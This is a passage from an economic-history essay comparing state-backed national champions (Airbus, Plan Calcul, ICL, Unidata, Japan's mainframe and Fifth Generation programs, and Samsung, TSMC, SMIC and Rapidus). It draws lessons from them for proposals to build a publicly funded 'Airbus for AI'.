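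Economists disagree about whether McDonnell Douglas could have survived without Airbus in the market. Seabright doubts that American competition authorities would have let Boeing buy it without Airbus to compete with the merged company. Without Airbus, the world would probably have had Boeing and a weak McDonnell Douglas, or Boeing alone, instead of the two strong manufacturers it has now. The subsidies may have prevented a monopoly, but it is hard to argue that they added a third lasting competitor. Unlike the shipyards that lost sales to China, makers of large airliners generally cannot survive at a small scale.

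Boeing's decisions also helped Airbus. American Compass (2023), a think tank that favors industrial policy, points out that Boeing cut research spending, outsourced heavily and returned cash to shareholders. Works in Progress notes that many observers date the change in Boeing's culture to the 1997 merger, six years after Airbus's first operating profit. Boeing's mistakes can therefore help explain how Airbus took the lead, but they do little to explain how it survived its first two decades.

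### Proposals for an "Airbus for AI"

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle called for a publicly funded, commercially run alternative to American AI companies in *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (2025), with Airbus as the blueprint. Three months later she co-wrote *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a detailed plan that proposes a "Public AI Company" for middle powers such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Each country would contribute a national company or laboratory, such as France's Mistral or Japan's RIKEN. The joint company would share compute, train the base models and sell a single product. National members would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centers, much as national airlines operate aircraft they buy from Airbus.

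Tan and colleagues mainly argue that middle powers together have enough talent and money but divide them among competing projects. A $30 million public model or a $500 million data center cannot compete with the leading developers, and many publicly funded models go unused. They also argue that the benefits of AI models spread far beyond the companies that sell them, so private investors will provide too few models on open terms. A consortium could reach a competitive size without one country controlling it.

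The proposal takes some lessons from Concorde. The company would start with about four laboratories instead of twenty, let managers make commercial decisions, avoid permanent national quotas and have a plan for closing if it fails. It would first build demand for existing open-weight models, to avoid spending $2 billion on a training run before knowing whether anyone wants the product. Tan and colleagues think ten people could build a first version in three months, using about $150,000 of compute. That would test whether the partners can work together, but it would provide little evidence about whether they could reach the frontier.

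Kilcoyne, in *Why the Airbus Model Won't Work for European Digital Policy*, objects that aircraft and digital products are too different. Aircraft designs change slowly, partly because each one needs safety certification, so Airbus could take more than two decades to reach stable profits. Digital products change constantly. They also become more useful as more people use them, so the leader tends to take most of the market. Kilcoyne adds that Airbus made costly mistakes even after it had succeeded. The A380 cost about $25 billion to develop, and Airbus sold only 251 of them.

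The most serious objection is about speed. Airbus waited three years for the A300B's first American customer, and the aircraft was still attractive when one arrived. An AI champion would have to keep releasing new models while it waited, so its sponsors would be paying for the equivalent of a new aircraft every few months. Their patience would help much less than it helped Airbus. Works in Progress similarly argues from the history of Airbus that governments are better at supporting firms in established markets where innovation is slow and incremental.

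Network effects are a weaker objection to this proposal. They matter a lot for social networks and online marketplaces, but a business can often replace one AI model with another without asking its customers to move. The leading AI companies' advantages come more from compute, talent, data and established distribution. Kilcoyne is criticizing plans to rebuild Europe's entire digital industry, from chips to applications, and some of the argument applies poorly to frontier models. Kilcoyne calls barriers to entry in software minimal, for example, which is true of many applications but not of training a leading model.

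Demand is a bigger difference. There were few airlines, and governments owned several of them, so a handful of ministers could give Airbus its first orders. AI companies serve hundreds of millions of people and many businesses. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes demand harder for governments to guarantee, though they still want public services to commit to buying the company's models. In mid-2025 Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in France, its home country. The one-dollar lease would also be hard to imitate, because American AI companies already let people try their products for free.

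Other features of the Airbus case apply more directly to AI. Seabright argued in 2005 that aerospace suits state sponsorship because fixed costs are high, unit costs fall with scale, and customers have fairly simple requirements, namely planes that carry a certain number of people a certain distance safely and on little fuel. In such an industry, persistence and a generous budget can count for more than flexibility. Seabright put most software in the opposite category. Frontier AI is closer to aerospace than the software of 2005 was, since training a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. But its customers want many different things, and what they want changes quickly.

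Buying foreign engines, as Airbus did, helps a champion commercially more than strategically. An AI champion that buys the best American chips will build better models than one that waits for domestic chips, but it stays exposed to American export controls. Airbus could accept dependence on a foreign supplier more easily because its main aim was to sell aircraft. Open-weight models have no equivalent in the history of aviation. A new AI developer can build on a rival's published model, but its customers can also use that model instead of buying the developer's.

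Governments would also need a way to decide when to end a program. Seabright found no evidence that politicians are worse than private investors at choosing projects, but thinks they are much worse at ending them. That reluctance prolonged Concorde, but it may also have kept Airbus going until it found customers. Tan and colleagues' milestones would therefore have to measure the right thing. A rule based on early orders might have closed both programs in 1976, while one based on running costs would have closed Concorde and kept the A300B. For an AI champion, the equivalent test would be whether organizations that are free to choose get better results for their money from its models than from foreign ones, since ministries may use the champion's models only because the government told them to.

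## Computers: Plan Calcul, Unidata and the Fifth Generation project

Airbus had years to find customers because aircraft designs change slowly, but computer makers had less time. IBM announced the System/360, a family of mainframes (the large machines that ran the payrolls and accounts of big organizations), in 1964, and had announced a successor by 1970. A government that set out to match IBM's current machines could expect newer ones to appear before its champion delivered. An AI champion would have even less time, but no other industry with a long record of national champions comes closer to AI's pace of change.

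### France's Plan Calcul

Two American decisions prompted Plan Calcul, France's national computer program. In 1964 General Electric bought half of Machines Bull, the country's main computer manufacturer. In May 1965 Washington refused export licenses for powerful IBM and Control Data machines that France's atomic energy commission wanted. According to Inria's *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), President Kennedy had decided in 1963 that American help would depend on France's nuclear policy and its integration into NATO.

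De Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul in 1966 under an official who answered directly to the prime minister. According to Sandholtz's *High-Tech Europe* (1992), the plan aimed to bring French computer makers "within competitive distance of American firms." The government merged two small firms into a champion called CII and founded a research institute that later became Inria. It budgeted FFr 450 million ($90 million) for 1967–1970 but spent about FFr 640 million. A second plan, for 1971–1975, had FFr 1,030 million in funding.

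CII's main task was to build mid-range business computers. The plan also included a large machine, the P4, but Inria describes this part as very vague, so the plan did little about the shortage that had prompted it. The shortage eased anyway, and by 1969 Control Data had 32 computers in France, including seven from the 6000 series that had interested the atomic energy commission. France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States. The government therefore spent most of its money on CII after the original danger had receded. An AI company founded in response to the 18-day controls of June 2026 could easily have the same experience.

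CII also struggled to sell its computers. As Alvarez and colleagues explain, its operating systems were incompatible with IBM's. A company that had written its accounting programs for an IBM machine would have had to rewrite them to use a French one, and few private firms saw a reason to. The government encouraged public bodies to buy French machines. According to *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the program's archives, officials had hoped to avoid an arsenal system but ended up with one. In such a system, common in weapons production, the state funds a product, directs its development and buys it. CII's sales therefore gave the government little idea of whether anyone would have chosen the machines freely.

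About a fifth of the first plan's money went to electronic components, most of it to Sescosem, the French chip champion. CII was supposed to reduce France's dependence on American exports, but it bought its most important parts, advanced chips, from American producers because inferior French ones would have been another handicap.

French policy worked better where it left room for competition. Mounier-Kuhn's *Les périphériques, un objet central* describes how competitive tenders and a wide choice of suppliers kept firms competing in peripherals, the equipment attached to a computer. SPERAC, the closest the sector came to a national champion, did not last long. The peripherals market was easier to enter than the mainframe market, so this doesn't prove that tenders would have saved CII.

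Alvarez and colleagues date the end of Plan Calcul to 1975, when CII was still behind IBM and losing money, but government spending continued. That year the government arranged for CII to merge with Honeywell-Bull, the American-controlled successor to Machines Bull, and took a majority of the new company. Sandholtz counts a third plan for 1976–1980, which gave the merged firm FFr 1,326 million. The government also covered CII's earlier losses and guaranteed FFr 4 billion in public purchases. Inflation had made francs worth much less by then, but the cost of ending a champion was clearly of the same order as the cost of running it. The company, by then called Bull, lost another FFr 1.35 billion in 1982.

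### Britain's ICL and the Unidata consortium

Britain followed a similar course and did somewhat better. In 1968 the government arranged a merger of the country's last two computer manufacturers into International Computers Limited (ICL), took a 10.5 percent stake and promised £13.5 million for research. In 1972 a new government began providing a further £40 million on terms that resembled launch aid. ICL had to repay the money only if its pretax profit reached 7.5 percent of revenue, which it never did.

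ICL inherited two incompatible product lines, one of which could run IBM software. It kept both and designed a third, introduced in 1975, that was compatible with neither. Sandholtz thinks the company made this decision more for technical than commercial reasons. Customers who had to rewrite their software anyway could just as well move to IBM, and many did.

Public buyers helped ICL early on. It received 94 percent of central government orders in its first year, while IBM's share fell from 32 percent in 1966 to 13 percent in 1968. By 1977, however, government orders made up only 7 percent of ICL's business. IBM had about 40 percent of the British market in 1975, compared with more than half in France, West Germany and Italy. ICL may deserve some credit for IBM's smaller British share, although its predecessors had been strong before the merger. But ICL did not achieve independence. In the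 early 1980s it sold a large mainframe made by Fujitsu, and its own advanced models contained 43 chips that Fujitsu had developed. The British telecommunications firm STC bought ICL in 1984.

Unidata, a consortium of CII, West Germany's Siemens and the Dutch company Philips, was the most direct attempt to build an Airbus for computers. Siemens had been building mainframes under license from the American company RCA. After RCA left the computer business in 1971, CII offered to replace it as a source of technology. Philips joined the talks, and in July 1973 the three companies announced a common family of computers that would all run the same software. Philips would make the two smallest models and CII the two largest, and Siemens and CII would share the middle of the range. Together the three had about 9 percent of the European market.

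By 1975 Siemens and Philips were selling their machines, but CII was late. Committees from the three companies ran the project so slowly that the partners decided to set up a joint headquarters in Brussels. CII asked the French government to support this, which reopened an argument in Paris about whether CII should instead merge with Honeywell-Bull. The new government of Valéry Giscard d'Estaing chose the merger in May 1975. Siemens and Philips refused to share their plans with a firm partly owned by an American competitor, and the consortium had broken up by December.

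Works in Progress blames the lack of a clear leader, which left each partner promoting its own hardware and software and duplicating the others' engineering. It finds a similar fault in Quaero, a 2005 Franco-German search engine project. Sandholtz puts more weight on the French government's decision. The two explanations are compatible. Airbus had one team in charge of design and sales, so a partner could leave, as Britain did, without taking half the product range with it. In Unidata, CII was responsible for the largest machines, and nobody could easily replace it.

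Sandholtz argues that European governments accept joint projects only after their national strategies have visibly failed. In 1975 France still believed it had a better national option. The "Airbus for AI" proposal would face the same difficulty if a member government preferred a deal between its own laboratory and an American developer.

### Japan's mainframe makers

Japan was probably slightly behind Europe in electronics in the 1960s. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) protected computer makers with tariffs and quotas and restricted foreign investment. IBM was one of only two American computer and chip firms that could set up their own subsidiaries in the country. MITI also paid for research, but did not try to create a single champion. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and several others shared the patents from joint projects but competed for the same customers.

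Rental finance was just as important. Most computer users rented their machines, which was hard on small manufacturers. If a computer sells for $1 million and rents for $20,000 a month, the manufacturer waits 50 months to collect the price, so the faster it wins customers, the more cash it needs. In 1961 Japan's manufacturers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company, which borrowed cheaply from the state's development bank, bought computers from the manufacturers and rented them out. Manufacturers got their money at once and could spend it on the next model. Customers still chose which make they wanted, and manufacturers had to buy back returned machines, so an unpopular computer cost its maker money. CII's public buyers imposed no comparable discipline on it.

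Several Japanese firms started with licenses from American companies such as RCA and Honeywell. Fujitsu and Hitachi later designed mainframes that ran IBM's software, so customers could leave IBM without rewriting their programs. In 1982 the FBI arrested employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric for trying to buy confidential information about IBM's products.

In 1976 MITI, the state telephone company NTT and the five largest computer makers began a joint program to develop denser chips, with about $121 million of government money. Sandholtz credits the program with the advances that let Japanese manufacturers build IBM-compatible machines that outperformed IBM's. From 1978 Siemens had its largest models built to Fujitsu designs. By the early 1980s two of Europe's champions, Siemens and ICL, depended on Japanese ones.

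The table gives worldwide computing revenue in billions of current US dollars, from industry rankings that Sandholtz reproduces.

| Company | 1978 | 1983 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 17.1 | 36.5 | 55.0 |
| Fujitsu | 1.2 | 2.8 | 11.0 |
| NEC | 0.7 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| Hitachi | 1.8 | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| Siemens | 0.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Bull (CII-Honeywell-Bull in 1978) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| ICL (parent company STC in 1988) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

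The combined computing revenue of Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi was 22 percent of IBM's in 1978 and 54 percent in 1988. The yen rose from about 210 to the dollar to about 128 over that period, which inflates the 1988 figure. At the 1978 exchange rate, it would have been about 33 percent. No Japanese firm overtook IBM, but Japan had three companies that could match IBM's main product, while no European country had any.

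The personal computer then reduced the value of what Japan's mainframe makers had achieved. IBM introduced its version in 1981, with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Because other manufacturers could buy the same parts, much of the profit moved to Intel and Microsoft, which the Japanese firms could not easily copy. By 1988 Apple's computing revenue was $4.4 billion, and Compaq, founded in 1982, had $2.1 billion, nearly as much as ICL's parent. NEC dominated personal computers in Japan for years but sold far fewer abroad. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993.

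Firms without state support were no safer. Nixdorf, the most successful German computer company of the 1970s, refused government aid and made more than half of its sales abroad. It specialized in desk-sized office computers for medium-sized businesses, a product that European firms had largely developed. Franke and Röhr, in *Small Business Computers made in Europe (1960s–1980s)*, argue that the personal computer left those manufacturers without a future and that the crisis soon reached IBM and the American minicomputer maker DEC. Siemens took over Nixdorf in 1990.

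Japan thus caught up in mainframes just as the market shifted away from them. The policy still had lasting value, because Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC remained large companies with engineers and factories that they could use for other products. But about two decades of support produced a strong position that lasted roughly one decade. The equivalent in AI would be a shift to another kind of model just as a follower matched the current one.

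### The Fifth Generation project

MITI had already tried to avoid being a follower. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japan presented its plan for a "fifth generation" of computers, after those based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The new machines were meant to reason as well as calculate, and to understand people speaking ordinary language. The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project ran from 1982 to 1992 and was one of the first large national AI programs.

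The designers of the Fifth Generation project bet on logic programming. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas in an ordinary program the programmer lists the steps the computer must take. The facts might be that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yuki's parent, and a rule might be that a parent of someone's parent is that person's grandparent. If asked for Yuki's grandparents, the computer searches the facts for a parent of Yuki's parent and finds Aiko. Expert systems, the most commercially promising form of AI at the time, stored the knowledge of doctors or engineers in much the same way.

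Such searches are slow when there are thousands of rules, but many of the steps don't depend on one another, so the project planned computers with up to a thousand processors working in parallel. It measured their speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is one application of a rule. The target was between 100 million and 1 billion, while a good machine at the time reached perhaps 100,000.

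MITI set up a dedicated laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), with researchers from NTT and the main computer manufacturers. The original budget was about $400 million over ten years. Spending in the first three years was $33.7 million, below the planned $40 million. In total, MITI spent a little over ¥50 billion, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates but much less at 1982 rates. The program was small by industry standards, since an average of $40 million a year was about a thousandth of IBM's computing revenue in 1983.

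ICOT first built a single-processor machine for logic programs, then a language called KL1 for writing parallel ones, and finally five prototype parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors. The prototypes worked, and researchers used them for legal reasoning, chip design and genetic sequence analysis. A theorem prover written at ICOT settled some open questions in algebra.

The parallel language, KL1, gave up automatic search, which was part of what had made logic programming attractive. When several rules might apply, an ordinary logic program tries one, and if that fails it goes back and tries another. Keeping track of these alternatives across hundreds of processors is difficult, so KL1 picked one rule that passed a preliminary test and discarded the rest. This made it good for coordinating processors, but a program could miss a valid answer unless the programmer wrote by hand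 the search that the computer was supposed to do.

Ordinary hardware also caught up. Suppose a specialized machine starts out ten times faster than a general-purpose one at the same price, and general-purpose processors double in speed every 18 to 24 months. The specialized machine loses its advantage in five to seven years unless its designers improve it equally fast. Intel could spread the cost of a new chip over millions of computers, while ICOT's partners made only a handful of machines. By the early 1990s, a standard workstation with good software ran logic programs fast enough that few customers had reason to buy a special machine. Companies had also lost much of their enthusiasm for expert systems, which were expensive to maintain because people had to write and update every rule.

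The project produced no important commercial product, and in 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone. The project's defenders point to the researchers it trained and to its influence on parallel programming. The planners were also right that AI would need massively parallel hardware. But the breakthrough eventually came from neural networks, which learn patterns from data instead of following rules that people write. They run on specialized chips that Nvidia first sold in large numbers to video game players.

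Catching up with IBM was easier to plan than the Fifth Generation project, because Japan's engineers could take apart an IBM machine and see what they had to match. In the Fifth Generation project, MITI had to guess which method would work and commit to it for a decade. A sovereign AI program would be taking the same gamble if it tried to leap past the leaders with a different kind of system. Training a conventional model avoids that gamble but carries the risk the mainframe makers faced of arriving late.

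### The response abroad

The project had its largest effects outside Japan. A British delegation of civil servants, academics and businesspeople came home from the 1981 conference alarmed about how British industry would compete. The government quickly appointed a committee under John Alvey, the technical director of British Telecom, which recommended a large program of joint research. Margaret Thatcher's government disliked subsidizing industry but approved a budget of £350 million (about $550 million at the time), of which £200 million was public money, though it cut the maximum grant from 60 to 50 percent of a project's cost. The Alvey program ran from 1984 to 1990 and covered chips, software engineering, AI and how people interact with computers.

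The European Commission had wanted a joint electronics program since 1979, but governments had shown little interest. In late 1981, Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, brought together the heads of Europe's twelve largest computer and electronics companies and argued that separate national programs would only duplicate each other's work. This led to a research program called ESPRIT, and ministers approved its first phase in February 1984. The budget was 1.5 billion European Currency Units (ECU), or about $1.2 billion, half of it from the participants. They spent the five-year budget in three years, and the European Community then approved a second phase of about 3.2 billion ECU.

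ESPRIT and Alvey both borrowed the Japanese practice of having competitors work together on research that was still far from a product. This helps explain why ESPRIT survived when Unidata had not, because Siemens and Philips could share results without either giving up part of its product range. The same practice meant that ESPRIT could strengthen Europe's companies only indirectly. Europe's share of the world semiconductor market fell from about 12 percent in 1983 to 10 percent in 1988, though nobody knows how far it would have fallen without ESPRIT.

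The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983, with $600 million for its first five years. It funded chips, new computer designs, AI and military applications, including a driverless vehicle for the Army and a "pilot's associate" to help Air Force crews. American companies also set up a joint research firm, and Sweden founded an institute of computer science in 1985 with ICOT partly in mind.

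Alvey, Strategic Computing and the first phase of ESPRIT together committed about $1.5 billion in public money, nearly four times the planned budget of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Not all of this spending was a response to Japan. Alvey is the clearest case, since its committee was a direct reaction to the conference. The Commission had begun its studies for ESPRIT in 1980, before the announcement, so the Japanese project mainly made reluctant governments easier to persuade. Sandholtz attributes Strategic Computing chiefly to the American military's growing reliance on advanced electronics, though its supporters used Japan as an argument when they asked Congress for money.

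The American programs in turn alarmed Europe. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defense against nuclear missiles with a projected initial budget of $26 billion. The plan was not meant to affect Europe's computer industry, but French officials feared that it would subsidize American electronics firms, attract European scientists and put the results behind security controls. President Mitterrand responded in April 1985 by proposing a European research program called EUREKA, without any details of its content or structure, and 17 states approved it in outline three months later. It became one of Europe's largest civilian technology programs, with projects worth almost 6 billion ECU by 1990.

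These governments reacted to announcements, years before anyone could judge the results. The Fifth Generation project had built almost nothing when Britain approved Alvey, and the money was long spent by the time the project ended in disappointment in 1992. In formal models of AI races, each side's effort similarly depends on what it believes about the others. The reactions of the 1980s were fairly harmless because they mostly funded civilian research and nobody had to choose between speed and safety.

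Other governments took Japan seriously because its chip program had just succeeded. A middle power without such a record would probably cause much less alarm by announcing an AI champion, and its neighbors might respond by asking for a share of the work. An announcement by the United States or China would be far more likely to set off programs elsewhere, as the reaction in Paris to the June 2026 directive suggests.

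## Chips: South Korea, Taiwan and China

Japan's lead in memory chips, which alarmed Western governments in the early 1980s, lasted little more than a decade. In 1983 South Korean firms mostly assembled foreign-made chips, but by 1992 one of them sold more memory than any Japanese company. Taiwan started from an equally low base and became the main manufacturer of the world's most advanced processors. China has spent more than either but remains behind.

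Chipmaking resembles frontier AI in several ways. Factories cost billions of dollars, and for decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 18 months, so a follower's product could be obsolete by the time it was released. Much of the skill is also tacit, meaning that engineers learn it on the job and cannot fully write it down. As a result, two factories with the same machines can have very different yields (the share of chips that work), just as two laboratories with the same processors can train models of very different quality.

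### Samsung

In February 1983 Samsung's chairman, Lee Byung-chul, committed the company to making dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips, which hold the data a computer is currently using. Kim (1997), in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics of the Korean Semiconductor Industry*, explains that Samsung chose DRAM because the market was large and the Japanese had already shown that latecomers could succeed in it. DRAMs were also fairly simple to design, so a newcomer could compete on manufacturing.

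Samsung's first two generations of memory chips, which stored about 64,000 and 256,000 bits, used designs licensed from the American firm Micron. Samsung had few qualified engineers at home, so it set up a subsidiary in Silicon Valley that developed products and passed them to the factory in Korea. It also recruited Koreans who had trained and worked in the United States, such as Chin Dae-je, who left IBM in 1987. By 1985 Samsung had developed a one-megabit chip of its own design.

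The chip market collapsed just as Samsung entered it. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in mid-1984 to $0.30 a year later. By the end of 1986 Samsung had lost about $250 million on chips, yet it kept building factories. In 1984 and 1985 it invested three times its chip sales, using money from its profitable telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement to stop selling chips below cost, and Japanese firms cut production as demand from American computer makers rose. The resulting shortage let Samsung recover five years of investment in about one year.

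Japan's share of DRAM sales fell from nearly 80 percent in 1987 to 57 percent in 1991, while Korea's rose from 3 percent to nearly 19 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars*. Samsung was about six months behind the leaders in the four-megabit generation, which it began to mass-produce in 1989, and it became the largest DRAM seller in 1992, according to The Elec. Counting from 1983, Samsung needed about six years to come close to parity and nine to take the lead.

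Researchers dispute how much credit the Korean government deserves for this. Kim found that chipmakers got no meaningful direct help during the losses of 1983 to 1986. A joint project on four-megabit chips followed, with about $50 million of public money and $47 million from Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar. Samsung had already started work on the chip and refused to share what it knew. But the committee that assessed each firm's progress included staff from its rivals, so Hyundai and Goldstar still learned a good deal. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász et al., 2026) gives the state more credit, citing research that the government paid for most of the country's semiconductor R&D through the 1980s. Both accounts may be partly right. Chips got little from the 1970s drive, but its cheap loans had made the conglomerates rich enough to survive the losses.

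Hyundai's experience suggests that money and licenses were not enough. It bought designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but fewer than 30 percent of its 256K chips worked. Hyundai improved by manufacturing for Texas Instruments, which supplied a proven design and bought the output, and it first made a profit on chips in 1988.

Korea's success was more technical and commercial than strategic. In 1994 the country exported about 90 percent of the chips it made, mostly memory, and imported about three quarters of the chips it used and 91 percent of its chipmaking equipment. Korea's entry increased the number of memory producers only temporarily. According to Asia Business Daily, price wars bankrupted Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, leaving Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with most of the market. Elpida had combined the DRAM businesses of NEC and Hitachi, and the Japanese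 government had put money into it three years before it failed.

### Taiwan's ITRI, UMC and TSMC

Taiwan had no conglomerates that could absorb such losses, so its government took the early risk. In 1973 it founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public laboratory with 400 employees, ten of whom had doctorates. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* describes how Pan Wen-yuan, an engineer at the American company RCA, drew up a plan to license a chipmaking process. The government agreed to spend $10 million.

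ITRI considered 14 possible partners, according to an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2012), and signed a ten-year agreement with RCA in 1976. It sent 35 to 40 people to RCA's plants for six to twelve months, as Business Next reports. Separate groups studied design in New Jersey, manufacturing in Ohio, testing in California and equipment in Florida. The process they brought home made features 7.5 microns wide, when the best American factories had reached 3 microns. But it was reliable and suited electronic watches, which did not need the latest chips. ITRI opened a demonstration factory in 1977. Within six months its yield was 70 percent, compared with 50 percent at RCA.

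In 1980 ITRI turned the factory over to a new company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), along with the engineers who ran it. By 1985 UMC was Taiwan's most profitable company, though it was still well behind the technological frontier. ITRI aimed for 15 percent of its staff to leave each year, whereas an ordinary national champion would have tried to keep them. About 85 percent of those who left joined Taiwanese firms.

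Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) followed in 1987. Morris Chang, then ITRI's president and previously a senior executive at Texas Instruments, doubted that Taiwan could design advanced chips to compete with American and Japanese ones, so he proposed a foundry, a factory that makes only chips other companies have designed. Taiwan's government put up 48 percent of the capital. Philips, a Dutch company, contributed its manufacturing technology and paid $58 million for 27.5 percent, which implies a public stake of roughly $100 million.

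TSMC had few direct competitors at first, and because it did not compete with its customers, they could show it their designs without helping a rival. It also made it possible to start companies, such as Nvidia, that sell chips without paying for a factory. Firms without factories now make up roughly 80 to 90 percent of semiconductor firms. TSMC's entry therefore increased competition in chip design, even though it eventually left very few companies able to manufacture the most advanced chips.

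TSMC overtook Intel in manufacturing technology around 2018, 31 years after its founding and 42 years after the RCA agreement. Taiwan's route was much slower than Samsung's, but it required far less patience from taxpayers, because UMC and TSMC earned money while they were behind. ITRI became less important once the companies could do better research. UMC objected in 1990 that ITRI's new chip program would give its competitors an unfair advantage, and legislators halved ITRI's budget in 1994.

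ITRI's success in chips does not prove that Taiwan had found a method that would work in other industries. Expert advisers also persuaded the government to make biotechnology a priority in 1982. Thirty years later it was unclear whether the results justified the investment, according to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*.

### How much followers learn from leaders

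Goldberg and colleagues tried to measure learning across borders with data on what buyers paid foundries. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019. The responses identify the country that made each order but not the factory. In their model a foundry's cost of making a chip is proportional to H^(−0.36), where H is its experience:

H = 1 + (its past output of that generation) + 0.18 × (its past output of other generations) + 0.14 × (other countries' past output of that generation).

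Doubling H cuts costs by about 22 percent, because it multiplies them by 2^(−0.36), or about 0.78. A foundry learns about seven times as much from a chip it makes itself as from one made by a foreign foundry. But the rest of the world has usually made so many more chips that foreign experience still matters a great deal, especially to a latecomer.

Suppose a foundry has made 100 units of one generation and no other chips, while foreign foundries have made 1,000. Its experience is 1 + 100 + 140 = 241, where the 140 comes from learning from the foreign foundries. If it could learn nothing from abroad, its experience would be 101 and its costs about 37 percent higher. Engineers would keep what they already know under export controls, so a real cutoff would raise costs by less at first and by more with each new generation.

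The evidence for these spillovers is that followers such as China entered each generation at lower prices than Taiwan and Japan had, after allowing for wages and quality. The low early prices might instead reflect subsidies for new production. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule that out, though they saw the same pattern in every follower country they studied. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier version of the analysis, in *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues, 2025), put the learning rate at 44 percent, with a confidence interval from 21 to 60 percent. The data exclude memory chips, so the estimates do not directly explain Samsung's rise.

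If the spillovers are real, foreign chipmakers would lose sales to a subsidized firm but also learn something from it. China's shipbuilding subsidies, by contrast, mostly took sales from foreign yards. The learning depends on companies continuing to trade and work together, since they can refuse to share what they know.

Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a semiconductor industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan's government negotiated licenses for its firms, and Korea's three chipmakers formed 22 alliances with foreign companies between 1983 and 1985. Japanese firms shared much less technology with the Korean firms than American firms did, because the Japanese firms expected to compete with them.

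### China's chip fund

China has tried to build a chip industry since the 1960s. From the 1980s it sought joint ventures with foreign companies, but it had little to offer them. Goldberg and colleagues draw on work by the political scientist John Minnich, who argues that China could not trade access to its market for technology, as it did with cars, because until the 2010s it bought too few chips for its own use.

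In 2014 China's government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) in its first phase, 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) in a second that began in 2019, and 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in a third that began in 2024. Provinces have invested much more. Goldberg and colleagues' figures imply that China committed about $500 billion to chips between 2010 and 2022, or $42 for every $1,000 of average annual GDP, compared with $51 in South Korea. They could not check the methods of the market research firm that estimated provincial spending. The totals also include the full value of loans and share purchases, so the true subsidy is smaller.

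China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), opened in Shanghai in 2000 under a founder who had worked at Texas Instruments and in Taiwan. It hired engineers from TSMC, which sued it twice over trade secrets and won settlements. In 2017 it recruited Liang Mong-song, who had helped develop advanced processes at both TSMC and Samsung.

The most advanced chips need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML deliver it. The United States restricted sales to SMIC in 2020 and to all advanced Chinese factories in 2022. SMIC turned to older machines it already had. Their light has a longer wavelength and cannot print such fine lines in one step, so engineers print each layer in several passes. This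 works, but it takes longer and allows more errors, which raises costs and lowers the yield.

In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC, five years after TSMC began mass-producing that generation. In late 2025 analysts took apart a newer Huawei phone and found that SMIC had improved its process, but not to the level of the 5-nanometer process TSMC introduced in 2020. By then TSMC was starting production at 2 nanometers. SMIC kept advancing under export controls, but it remained at least five years behind TSMC and was not closing the gap.

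Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate majority-owned by Tsinghua University, bought chip companies with borrowed money and in 2015 tried to buy Micron for $23 billion. It defaulted on its bonds in 2020 with debts of about 200 billion yuan, and a court transferred it to new investors in 2022. Its chairman later received a suspended death sentence for corruption. But one of its companies, Yangtze Memory, survived and became competitive in flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off.

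Wuhan Hongxin, founded in 2017, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on factories for 14- and 7-nanometer chips. Its founders had no record in chipmaking, but they hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and obtained an ASML machine, which they soon pledged as collateral for a bank loan. The money ran out in 2020, and the company closed the next year without having made a chip. Hiring a famous executive and obtaining the right equipment had been enough to win funding from local officials. Taiwan's government had a much better way to judge its own program, because anyone could count how many of the chips from its demonstration factory worked.

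China still had no frontier technology in chip manufacturing at the start of 2026, according to Goldberg and colleagues. They put China's market share at less than 1 percent in chip design software and 1 percent in manufacturing tools, though those figures are several years old and China has expanded since. Press reports in December 2025 described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that former ASML engineers had helped build. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. China's rivals also spent heavily, but they could buy the technology, so China's shortfall does not show that its subsidies were wasteful by the industry's standards.

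### Japan's Rapidus

Japan's current attempt, Rapidus, has access to advanced foreign technology that SMIC lacks. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded it in 2022 and together invested only 7.3 billion yen (about $50 million). It licensed a 2-nanometer process from IBM, sent engineers to IBM's research site in New York State, and bought an EUV machine from ASML. In July 2025 it made its first working 2-nanometer transistors at a plant in Hokkaido. It plans mass production in 2027.

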